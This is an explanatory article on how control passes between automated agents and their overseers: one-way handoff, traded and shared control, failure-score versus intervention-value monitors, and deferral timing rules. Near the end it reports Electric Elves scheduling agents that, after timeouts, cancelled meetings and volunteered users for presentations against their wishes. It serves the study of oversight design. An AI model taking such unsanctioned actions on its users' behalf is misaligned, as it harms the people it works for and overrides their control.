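# One-way handoff versus shared or intermittent control between AI agents and overseers

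## What it means to hand over, trade or share control

Automated agents such as driverless cars, robot arms and language models that run commands on a computer sometimes face situations they cannot handle alone. Many therefore work with an overseer that can take over from the agent or correct it. The overseer can be a person, another model (stronger or weaker) or a simple controller. The system's designers have to decide whether control passes to the overseer for good, passes back and forth, or is shared by both at once. Engineers have worked on this choice since the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles and aircraft cockpits, later for cars and robots, and more recently for agents built on language models.

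Suppose a software agent has to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The job has 100 steps, and an engineer is on call as overseer. The agent completes 39 steps without trouble, but at step 40 it finds two conflicting versions of several thousand records. It has to delete one version and cannot tell which is current. An episode is one task from start to finish, which here means all 100 steps.

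In a one-way handoff, the engineer takes over at step 40 and does the remaining 61 steps. The agent does not act again in that episode, even if steps 41 to 100 are just the routine copying it does well. Step-level intervention takes much less of the engineer's time. The engineer decides what to do at step 40 (keep the version with the later date, say), and the agent then carries on. If the agent gets stuck twice more, the engineer will have dealt with three of the 100 steps and been interrupted three times. Under shared control, the agent and the engineer edit the same migration script at the same time from step 40 on, and the script that runs contains both sets of changes. This example is slightly strained because the job comes in separate steps. Shared control is better suited to continuous tasks such as steering, where two forces can act on one wheel.

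The engineer could also take over for steps 40 to 55, clean up the conflicting records, and return the job to the agent. This is traded control, in which the agent and overseer control the same task at different times and control can pass either way. Step-level intervention is a form of traded control with very short turns.

### Sharing and trading

The terms "sharing" and "trading" control go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT report on remotely operated undersea vehicles and manipulators. In their usage, a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. By these definitions, a one-way handoff is a trade in which control is not handed back.

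Later work in robotics defined traded control to include giving control back. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes a robot that does most of a task on its own. A human takes complete control for a difficult subtask, or to get the robot out of danger, and then returns control to the robot. The paper places this arrangement in the middle of a scale that runs from teleoperation, where the human controls every movement, to teaming, where the robot receives goals like any other member of the team.

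Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes three kinds of sharing. In extension, one party adds to what the other can do, as power steering adds to a driver's strength. In relief, the computer reduces the person's workload, as when a lane-keeping system applies some of the torque that holds a car in the middle of its lane. In partitioning, each party takes a different part of the function, as when the driver steers and the computer controls the speed. Whether partitioning counts as sharing depends on how broadly the task is defined, since the driver and computer share the driving but the driver does all the steering.

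*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats traded control as a kind of shared control in which assistance is all or none, because if a system blends two parties' commands by giving each a weight, switching is the special case where one weight is always 1 and the other 0. But this classification hides a practical difference. A person who gets the wheel back after twenty minutes lacks the continuous feel for what the car is doing that they would have had with their hands on the wheel.

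### Four design choices

Two systems that trade control can still differ in most of their design. A phrase like "human takeover" combines four decisions that a builder can make separately: who triggers the transfer, how much control passes, whether it can return, and what the party without control does in the meantime.

Systems differ in who starts a change of control. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, call a system adaptable if the human starts the change and adaptive if the automation does. Adaptable systems add to the human's workload because the human must decide when to step in. Adaptive systems remove that burden but give the automation the authority to delegate. In a mixed-initiative system, either side may start the change. The term describes who may act first, so it is compatible with both trading and sharing control.

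People use the term "mixed initiative" loosely. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, insist that initiative is mixed only when each member of the team has the authority to intervene and take it, and they complain that many systems with the label let only the human do so. Kortenkamp and colleagues use the term in the title of their paper, but their early implementation doesn't meet this test because the human starts every change in the robot's level of autonomy. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) compares two versions of one setup, in which a robot either follows a joystick or drives itself to a point on a map. In the human-initiative version, only the operator can switch between these modes, by pressing a button. The mixed-initiative version also gives the robot's software the authority to switch.

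Something outside both parties can also trigger a change of control. *AutoPILOT* (2026) describes a system for playing video games in real time, where a language model is too slow to choose every move. The model writes a small program to play the game, then waits as a sort of overseer. Control returns to the model if the program requests it or finishes. It also returns if the surrounding software detects that the game is waiting for a choice, that most of the screen has changed and then held still, or that the program has run for 120 seconds. The time limit is for cases where a problem goes undetected.

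A transfer of control can cover anything from one answer to the rest of the episode. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used both long and short transfers in experiments on language-model agents. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an expert planner or the stronger model GPT-5.4 takes over and completes the episode. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, the intervention carries out the next three steps of a known correct solution and then returns control to the agent. The first is a one-way handoff and the second is a step-level intervention, though both could be logged as "handoff".

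The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents do together, distinguishes a "whisper" from a "handoff". A whisper is a narrow question that an agent can send with a deadline and a default answer, such as whether to refund a customer or replace the goods. A handoff transfers the active work itself, for instance at a change of shift. Control can also pass for only some functions. Inagaki describes how pilots may keep control of sideways navigation in the climb after takeoff and leave vertical navigation to the automation.

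Returning control to a robot takes preparation, because after a human has worked on part of a task, the robot lacks an up-to-date picture of the world. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of a human who forgets to secure a fastener that should be secured before the robot resumes. More often, the human leaves a tool at a slightly different angle. In either case the robot resumes with wrong information about the task, which they regard as a main danger of traded control. A one-way handoff avoids this danger because nobody has to brief the agent again.

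Their remedy concerns the last of the four choices, what the idle party does. While the human works, the robot keeps its sensors running and checks off the steps as the human completes them. In one example from a simulated space station, the human is supposed to pick up a light with the robot's left arm but mistakenly grasps a fire extinguisher with the right. The robot keeps waiting for the left arm to grasp, and the task continues once the human notices and corrects the mistake. Afterwards the robot also has a record of the extinguisher in its right arm, but only because the builders had foreseen this kind of mistake and added a step that scans the other arms after a human grasp.

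In other systems, the party not in control does almost nothing. In *AutoPILOT*, the model produces nothing while a program plays, though after the program requests a handoff, it may keep playing while the model reads the reason. The game does not stop for either of them. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control of the environment or of steps in the work. They point out that for both, the designer must decide whether the agent aborts at once or finishes its current step, and how to undo what it has just done.

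The table compares some of these systems. The last row covers remote assistance at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, as described in its *Advice, not control* (2026).

| System | Who triggers the transfer | How much passes | Can control return? | What the idle party does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ALFWorld | A monitoring program | The rest of the episode | No | The agent stops |
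| Zhang and colleagues, ScienceWorld | A monitoring program | Three steps | Yes | The agent waits |
| Kortenkamp and colleagues, semi-autonomous mode | The human, when the robot asks before each basic action | One action | Yes | The robot monitors the human's action |
| *AutoPILOT* | The program, an event in the game or a timer | Play, until the model delegates again | Yes | The program stops, or plays on after a handoff request |
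| Waymo | The car | The answer to a question, which the car may reject | The car never gives up the driving | Remote staff do not watch the car between requests |

Waymo's arrangement barely counts as step-level intervention, since the car makes the final decision. Other companies give remote operators more control. Tesla told the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

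### One-way with respect to what, and to whom?

A handoff is only ever one-way relative to an episode. Inagaki tells of a crew that has prepared an automatic landing when air traffic control, because of strong winds, sends the aircraft to a runway without the equipment for one. The pilots disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand. If the episode is the approach, this is a one-way handoff. If it is the whole flight, it is one trade among several, since the pilots flew the takeoff and the automation flew the cruise. In the same way, the agent that lost the database job at step 40 may well start another job the next morning. So a claim that one-way handoff is safer or more wasteful than trading means little until one knows where the episode begins and ends. (The levels of driving automation, which sort cars by how much of the driving the human must still do or stand ready to do, leave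 this open too.)

Who receives control matters just as much. A person may know things that are missing from the agent's data, such as that the company changed its record format in March, but has to notice the request and then work out what the agent has done so far. A stronger model can read the full log in seconds and is available at night, but it still has to start from the situation the first agent has created. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 household tasks in which small models succeeded 24% of the time on their own. When GPT-5.4 took over in every episode, the rate rose to only 40%. Even the expert planner in their other ALFWorld experiments can fail, such as when an irreversible action has left no route to the goal or when too few steps remain.

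Control can also pass to a fallback controller, a simple, trusted controller that keeps the system safe but does the task less well or not at all. Several driverless-car companies told Markey's office that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will typically pull over to the side of the road. This protects the passengers, but someone else has to finish the trip. The office adds that the plan assumes the car can get off the road without help.

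### Slow, costly and partly informed overseers

The choice between handing over, trading and sharing control matters mainly because overseers take time to respond, cost money and have limited knowledge. Without these limits, an agent could consult an overseer at every step.

Human overseers are slow, and harm or loss can build up while a decision is pending. This is the wait cost. The driverless-car companies that gave Markey's office figures reported average one-way signal delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds between car and remote operator, and one of them, May Mobility, gave a worst case of 500. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers nearly seven metres in half a second. The person then has to look, think and answer, and the answer has to travel back. The delay hardly matters for a car standing at the kerb, and for the database job, an engineer who replies after lunch may be fast enough.

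Human overseers are costly, so there are few of them. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. This ratio is workable because the cars send requests for help only occasionally. If each car needed a person to share the steering, Waymo would need 3,000 people on duty whenever all the cars were out.

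Overseers are often only partly informed, or wrong about what they see. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote agent in Michigan answered no. The car had been safely stopped until then, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Markey's office asked whether the agent had been looking at outdated information, and why the car had followed the advice when the company had given assurances that its cars can reject a bad suggestion.

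## Choosing the moment to hand over

In the database example, the agent stopped at step 40 because it could tell it was stuck. Agents often can't tell, so many systems use a separate signal to decide when the overseer should step in. The usual signal is a failure score, an estimate of how likely the agent is to fail if it continues. The score may come from the uncertainty in the model's output or from a second program trained on records of past runs. When it crosses a threshold, control passes to the overseer.

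*ReDAct* (2026) applies this rule one step at a time. A small language model proposes an action, and the system estimates how uncertain the model is about it. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, a large model works out the action from scratch, and the small model then resumes. *LEASH* (2026) uses a similar score to decide when to bring in a stronger model, but acknowledges that the score estimates the weak agent's risk of failure rather than the benefit of escalating.

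*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the rule of handing over when the model is unsure to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. It also describes a 2018 objection by Madras and colleagues that the rule ignores how good the human is. In fraud detection, a purchase that confuses the model may confuse the analyst just as much. The analyst's time would be better spent on a purchase where the model is a little more confident but the analyst knows better. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which counts the model's error if the model decides, and the human's error plus a fixed penalty if the human decides. This method needs a human decision on every training case, which is hard to get when analysts normally review perhaps 5% of purchases.

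With agents there is a further complication, because the agent's earlier steps change what the overseer can still do.

### Risk of failure and the value of stepping in

Zhang and colleagues separate the quantities involved. Let h be everything so far in the episode, and utility be the final result minus the penalties incurred in reaching it.

- Failure probability, P(h): the probability that utility is zero or less if the agent continues from h.
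- Intervention value, I(h): the expected utility if the overseer steps in at h.
- Intervention advantage, A(h) = I(h) − C(h), where C(h) is the expected utility if the agent continues.

If the only options are to continue or to step in, the overseer should step in whenever A(h) is above zero. The probability of failure affects only C(h), which is one of the two quantities being compared.

Suppose the database agent could be in one of two states, each with an 82% chance of failure. In state A, it is about to delete one version of the conflicting records and has probably picked the wrong one. In state B, it has already deleted one version, probably the wrong one, and there is no backup. Success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. Zhang and colleagues use these values for household tasks, along with a small penalty for each step, which is omitted here. With these scores,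 the expected score for continuing is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 in both states.

Suppose an engineer in state A can look up the right version and succeeds 90% of the time. A handoff is then worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75, and the intervention advantage is 1.39. In state B, the engineer cannot bring the records back, so the chance of success stays at 18%. A handoff is worth −0.69, and the advantage is −0.05. If the system can also quit, for a utility of 0, quitting is best in state B.

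Any threshold on failure probability leads to the same decision in states A and B, and calibration doesn't change this. Calibration adjusts a score so that, for example, 80% of the runs scored 0.8 fail. An adjustment that only rescales the scores still gives A and B the same score. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated their agents' stated confidence this way and cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it did not improve.

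Stepping in can also spoil a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it scored the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or showed the agent a warning. On one set of questions that require several facts, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the method.

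Their explanation is simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would pay only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time on its own. It failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. In these experiments the agent always kept control, so the outcome depended on how well it could absorb a correction halfway through. A one-way handoff avoids that problem, but the overseer must then absorb the agent's half-finished work.

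A failure score can be accurate without helping to decide when to hand over. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor may confuse the difficulty of the task with trouble in the current run. Difficulty helps in choosing a model before the episode starts. But a hard task is hard from the first step, so difficulty alone gives no reason to intervene at step 40 rather than step 5.

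### Running every option from the same state

Ordinary logs record only the option the system took, so researchers cannot measure the intervention advantage directly from them. Zhang and colleagues used replayable simulations instead. In their main experiment, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B) attempted a household task. The researchers picked a point in the run, replayed the run to that point, and kept the replay only if it matched the original at every step. From there, they separately tested letting the agent carry on to the end, handing over to an expert planner, and stopping the episode.

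This gave them an outcome for every option, so they could measure a rule's regret, which is the utility of the best option minus the utility of the option the rule chose. They then trained monitors to choose among the three options. The monitors used the same 26 features of the run so far, the same kind of statistical model and the same procedure for setting thresholds, and differed only in their training label. Monitors trained to predict failure had an average regret of 0.513, compared with 0.094 for those trained to predict intervention value.

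Among states with a failure score above 0.7, stepping in was the best option in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed together along the scale, so raising the threshold would not have separated them. Chance explains little of this, because when the researchers ran each option five times from 72 household states, the best option changed in only 4.2% of them.

However, the planner in these experiments is close to an ideal overseer, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the monitors online, in the 300-task test with GPT-5.4 mentioned earlier, where the monitor chose after every step. The monitor based on failure scores handed over 48% of episodes, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A monitor trained on the outcomes of the different options handed over 35% of episodes, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every episode led to 40% success, presumably less than the second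 monitor achieved because the small models sometimes finish tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed.

The practical gain is less impressive than these percentages. Both monitors also quit more than a quarter of the episodes, and the test does not separate the effect of better handoffs from that of better quitting. After all deductions, the better monitor had an average utility of 0.020, against −0.146 for the one based on failure scores. Quitting every task at the first step would have scored −0.010. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to train a monitor, but the case for running this pair of models on these tasks is weak.

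Collecting the training data is also slow. Running both the agent and the overseer from each state took about twice as long as running the agent alone, although in a separate test a quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the gain. The method also needs an environment that can be replayed, because it tries both options from the same state, which isn't possible with a real car in traffic.

A failure score is enough when the overseer is equally likely to succeed from every state and intervening always carries the same penalty. The value of intervening is then constant, so a higher risk of failure always makes it more advantageous. In an example with maths questions from Zhang and colleagues, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and using an overseer who is always right carries a penalty of 0.1. Intervening is worth 0.9 and continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p, where p is the failure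 probability, so the system should intervene whenever p is above 1/15.

### An expert who finishes and one who takes a few steps

Zhang and colleagues also tried cutting the expert planner off after two or three steps instead of letting it finish. The table shows the average regret for each training label. The columns come from different sets of runs, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

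| What the monitor learned to predict | Expert finishes | Expert stops after two steps | Expert stops after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.513 | 0.232 | 0.347 |
| Utility if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.365 | 0.366 |
| Whether the intervention succeeds | 0.124 | 0.358 | 0.380 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 | 0.304 | 0.381 |
| Intervention value | 0.094 | 0.316 | 0.434 |
| Intervention value and utility of continuing, separately | 0.069 | 0.106 | 0.214 |

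When the expert finishes the episode, intervention value works very well as a single label. The agent will usually fail too in a state the expert cannot rescue, so a low value is a good reason to quit. Intervention advantage does slightly worse because it keeps only the difference between the value of handing over and the value of continuing. If a handoff is worth −0.4 and continuing is worth −0.9, the advantage is 0.5, which favors a handoff even though quitting is better than either.

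When the expert stops after two or three steps, the single labels lose their advantage, and only the monitors that estimate both utilities clearly beat the failure score. This is probably because such a short intervention succeeds only when the task is nearly done, so its value is a poor guide to how the agent would do alone. The evidence is thin, since each of these columns is based on six runs of 16 test states.

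The episode ended when the expert stopped, so the agent never resumed and this did not test step-level intervention. In the science simulation, ScienceWorld, the agent did resume after each three-step intervention. Training on the outcomes of the options cut regret there by 31%, from 0.245 to 0.169, compared with 78% on the household tasks, from 0.506 to 0.110.

These results do not establish that good timing matters less when the agent gets control back, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, scoring and episode length. The ScienceWorld states also all lay on the path of a known correct solution, so the agent had not yet done any damage that an overseer might be unable to repair. Zhang and colleagues did not run a clean comparison, which would use the same starting states and the same expert, and compare letting the expert finish with having it take three steps and give control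 back.

### A one-way handoff as a stopping problem

A one-way handoff can happen only once in an episode, so the system only has to choose when. This is an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the system can hand over and accept the expected result, or take a small penalty to watch the agent for another step.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works this out for a junior model that can pass a question to a senior one partway through its answer. Each further step by the junior costs k, escalation costs g, and a wrong final answer costs L. The senior is right with probability q. Let b be the current estimate of the probability that the junior will be right, with n steps to go. Handing over now has an expected cost of g + (1 − q)L, and letting the junior finish costs nk + (1 − b)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper than finishing if

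b < q − g/L + nk/L.

With L = 100, g = 10, k = 0.2, q = 0.9 and n = 20, the threshold is 0.84. If b is 0.80, handing over costs 20 and letting the junior finish costs 24, so under this rule the handover happens at once.

But the system could also wait one step and then decide. Suppose the next step will move the estimate to either 0.95 or 0.65, with equal probability. At 0.95 the junior should finish, at a cost of 3.8 + 5 = 8.8, and at 0.65 the system should hand over, at a cost of 20. Including 0.2 for the extra step, the average cost of waiting is 14.6, compared with 20 for handing over now. The average estimate is still 0.80, but waiting lowers the average cost because the system can act on what it learns.

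The full solution starts at the last step and works backwards. If V(t, b) is the lowest expected cost from step t on, then before the last step

V(t, b) = the smaller of g + (1 − q)L and k + E[V(t + 1, b′)],

where b′ is the estimate after the next step and E is the average over its possible values. Shaikh proves that the best policy is a threshold on b that may change from step to step. A higher estimate now makes high estimates later more likely, so the expected cost of continuing falls as b rises. The cost of handing over is the same for every b, so once continuing becomes the cheaper option, it remains so for all higher values of b.

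The proof assumes that q stays the same however long the junior works. This is again the special case in which a failure score is enough, and the assumption fails in state B of the database example. If the overseer's chance of success falls as the agent makes mistakes, waiting for more information does more harm than the price of a step accounts for. Shaikh also tested escalation with two code-writing models and found that escalating partway through beat checking finished answers at equal cost. That experiment used a constant threshold, so it did not test the stopping calculation.

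*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) partly accounts for whether a rescue is possible. Its handoff score multiplies the estimated probability that the strong model can do the task by the estimated probability that accumulated warning signs, such as repeated actions, have reached the point where a handoff is useful. The score therefore stays low on tasks beyond the strong model. But the first estimate comes from runs in which the strong model started from the beginning, and the second can only rise during an episode. An irreversible mistake cannot lower the score, so the method could still hand over in state B.

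In a simulation by Lei and Huang, the cheap model alone succeeded 45% of the time and the strong model alone 85%. At nearly equal cost, their one-way handoff succeeded 73.5% of the time and a rule that deferred single steps 63.0%. The single-step rule used only the latest warning sign, while the handoff rule used the whole history and features of the task. So the ten-point gap reflects better information as well as a different structure.

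### Deferring now or one step later

If control can return to the agent, the system has to decide again after each step the overseer takes. It compares the overseer taking the next step with the agent taking it, given that either may take any later step, instead of choosing who should do the rest of the task.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, built an early method around this comparison. Earlier learning-to-defer methods treated each decision on its own, which is risky in medicine because a drug chosen today affects which drugs will work next year. Their method starts with a fixed treatment policy (the agent), a clinician's policy (the expert) and a cost c for each deferral. It defers in a given state at time t if the following is probable enough:

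V(agent now, mixture later) < V(expert now, mixture later) − c.

Here V is the expected long-term outcome, and "mixture" means that the system keeps choosing between agent and expert. The method starts at the final step, where there are no later decisions to consider, and works backwards, so at step t it already has an estimate of where it will defer afterwards. Because it is uncertain how patients will respond, the method samples many plausible models of the patient from past data and counts how often deferring now gives the better expected outcome.

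This leads it to defer before anything has visibly gone wrong. Joshi and colleagues show this in a toy problem with eight states, where the agent's mistakes in three states make it more likely to reach a later state that carries a penalty. The full method deferred in those three states, while a version based only on the immediate reward deferred in the penalty state itself, when the harm was done. The full method averaged a total reward of 8.0 while deferring in about half the steps, compared with 5.5 for the expert alone and −1.8 for the agent alone. In a diabetes simulator, it also did better than the simulated clinician, 36.9 against 34.2, while deferring 40% of the time.

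One of their baselines deferred permanently and earned a reward of only 3.0 in the toy problem. The low reward may not be due to one-way handoff, because the baseline also had no knowledge of the expert's policy and so had to choose when to defer without being able to estimate the expert's abilities.

When an agent can defer repeatedly, each decision affects later steps as well as the current one. If requests queue for a few experts, deferring one case makes later cases wait, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) derives a threshold for deferral that accounts for this delay. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study a long project in which control can pass both ways and each switch carries a penalty. They found in records of coding agents that past errors help predict further ones. A new error is therefore a reason for the human to take over, and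 a period without errors is a reason to give control back, which is not an option in a one-way handoff.

### One switch or many

Rayan and Tewari (2025) tested both structures on the same writing task in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*. A predictor produces a sequence, such as the tokens (words or parts of words) of a summary, and an expert that takes more resources to use can produce some of it instead. A third model, the rejector, decides which parts each one produces.

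In token-level deferral, the rejector assigns each token to the predictor or the expert, based on the input and the text so far. The token is added to the text, and the predictor can use it when generating later tokens. The training loss is the average, over all positions, of the predictor's error where the predictor generates the token and a penalty for using the expert where the expert does. That penalty can include the expert's own errors.

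In one-time deferral, the rejector reads only the input and picks a position j in advance. The predictor writes everything before j, and the expert writes the rest. The rejector can also give the whole job to either of them. The loss is the error in the predictor's part plus a penalty for the expert's part, which includes a charge that grows with the number of tokens handed over. This loss jumps as the rejector changes its choice, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Rayan and Tewari replace it with a smoother loss and prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the smoother loss produces a rejector as good as one that minimises the original.

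They tried one-time deferral on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, here 50. A neural network began the route and a conventional solver completed it. Token-level deferral made no sense here, because supplying one city takes the solver about as much computation as completing the tour. They tried both one-time and token-level deferral on news summaries of up to 20 tokens, using a small and a larger language model. The table gives the area under a curve of error against the number of tokens deferred, where lower is better, with the improvement over random deferral in brackets.

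| Method | Travelling salesman | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | 306.1 | 1433.6 |
| Best method that defers whole answers | 287.0 (6.2%) | 1427.3 (0.4%) |
| One-time deferral | 270.9 (11.5%) | 1398.4 (2.4%) |
| Token-level deferral | Not tested | 1323.9 (7.6%) |
| Best possible | 0 (100%) | 1212.0 (15.5%) |

On the summaries, token-level deferral achieved about half of the possible improvement. The 2.4% for one-time deferral had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across five runs, so it may not be an improvement. One-time rules that handed over where the predictor was least confident did worse than random deferral on both tasks. This fits the evidence against relying on failure scores.

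The comparison favours token-level deferral in two ways. The curve counts only the tokens the expert writes, so ten separate one-token interruptions count the same as one block of ten tokens. This may be reasonable for two language models on one computer, but any overhead from switching would weaken the case for token-level deferral, and a human editor is unlikely to agree to supply every third word. The token-level rejector can also use the text written so far, while the one-time rejector must decide before the predictor has written anything. A stopping rule like Shaikh's would have taken the predictor's progress into account before handing over.

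In Lei and Huang's simulation, the one-way handoff performed better, but its rule had more information than the alternative. The better-informed rule performed better in both studies, so neither shows which structure would perform better if both rules had the same information.

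## Waiting for a slow overseer and taking control back

Most of the timing rules above assume that the overseer steps in as soon as the system asks. People often take minutes or hours to answer, and sometimes never do. Losses from the delay build up, so the agent needs a rule for how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes.

### Moving, waiting and moving again

The problem of the slow overseer first arose with remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. A signal relayed by satellite takes five to six seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth would see the result of each movement only after that delay. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a simple device under simulated delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation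 with transmission delay*, reported that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made one movement without feedback, waited to see the result, and then made the next. This avoids the overcorrection caused by steering continuously from a delayed picture.

It also makes completion times easy to predict. If a task needs N waits, the delay is d and the operator's reaction time is r, then roughly

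time with delay = time without delay + N × (d + r).

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, ten waits at a delay of 3.5 seconds add 37 seconds.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, checked this on a more capable arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, in an easier and a harder version of each task. They did 360 trials, half of them with a delay of 3.5 seconds. Nobody told them how to cope with the delay, and all of them moved and waited. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long, and the average time rose linearly with the number of waits. Final positioning suffered most, because it needed many small movements with a wait after each. The students also found it hard to keep their hands from drifting on the controls while they waited,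 so Black recommended a brake.

Move-and-wait appeared again in a later study of remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*. Participants began to move and pause at delays of up to 2.5 seconds, and the researchers had to impose a pace and a time limit to stop them. The strategy suits handling a block that stays where it is, but not driving in traffic, because the car keeps moving while its remote driver waits for the picture.

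Operators could lose less time to waiting by sending fewer, larger commands. In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer at the remote site that could make limited decisions under a person's supervision. In this form of traded control, the operator starts the trade by handing the computer a whole subtask, such as picking up a block, and takes control again afterwards.

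McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested an early version of supervisory control. Operators used a pair of simulated fingers to put a block into a hole, with delays of up to 12.8 seconds. Under direct control, the average time for three operators rose from about 85 seconds with no delay to about 259 seconds with the longest delay. Two of them then repeated the task with three automatic routines: one to grasp and lift the block, one to search for the hole, and one to lower and release the block.

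At the longest delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third, from 30.3 to 20.5 for one operator and from 24.2 to 16.4 for the other. They did not clearly save time. The first operator took 207 seconds with the routines and 210 or 260 without them, depending on the session, while the second took 286 with them and 230 without. The routines were slow, making the task take about 50% longer when there was no delay, and the operators still waited for confirmation. But both operators found the work much easier, so the routines mainly reduced the overseer's effort. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation: A preliminary evaluation* reported a later test in which trading control with a computer did shorten completion times compared with manual control.

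### Office agents that waited too long or not long enough

The delays in these experiments came only from the signal, because the operators were always at the controls and always answered. An overseer in an office may be in another meeting when the agent needs an answer.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe Electric Elves, a system that they and their colleagues used at the University of Southern California. Each user had a software agent, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would make it to a meeting on time. The agent could often track the user's location but did not know the user's intentions. The user knew the answer but could not be available to the agent all day. Here the user is the overseer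 and receives a single decision, after which the agent carries on, so this is a step-level intervention if the user answers.

The first version learned two sets of rules from each user's past choices, one for deciding what to do and one for deciding whether to ask the user first. If the agent asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues were left at the meeting room without word from the agent because its user had not replied.

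The developers then added a timeout. If the user did not answer within five minutes, the agent took the decision back and acted alone. This worked better at first, but the system had some dramatic failures once it ran around the clock. After one timeout, Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another, Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

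Two more failures had less to do with the timeout. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Another agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't include the nuisance to everyone else.

### A model of waiting

A five-minute limit can be reasonable for a small meeting if the agent's guess is nearly as good as the user's answer. It is too short if a wrong guess cancels an important meeting and the user would have answered in ten minutes. Scerri and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed limit with a calculation based on four quantities.

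- Decision quality: the expected value of the decision if the human makes it, Q_H, or if the agent does, Q_A. Both allow for mistakes and the harm they do.
- Response time: f(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(t) is the probability that no answer has come by then.
- Wait cost: W(t) is the total cost of leaving the decision open until t. It rises up to a deadline and then stays level, because by then the harm is done.
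- Buying time: for a fixed price, the agent can do something like postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which moves the wait cost back to an earlier and usually flatter part of its curve.

Take the strategy "ask, wait until T, then act". If the answer comes at some time t before T, the result is Q_H − W(t). If it does not, the agent takes the decision back, and the result is Q_A − W(T). The expected utility is the average of these results, weighted by their probabilities:

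EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)].

If T is zero, the agent acts at once. If T has no limit, the decision passes to the human permanently, as in the first version of Electric Elves. Longer strategies add more terms. For example, the agent might ask, postpone the meeting, ask again and then act.

Scerri and colleagues prove three lemmas about these strategies. The first gives the condition under which the agent should eventually take control back. If, at any time t before the deadline, the expected further loss from waiting indefinitely is greater than Q_H − Q_A, the advantage of the human's decision over the agent's, then a strategy that ends with the agent acting is better than one that leaves the decision with the human. This expectation must be conditional on the human not having answered by time t. The printed formula omits that condition, although the argument about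 memoryless response times depends on it.

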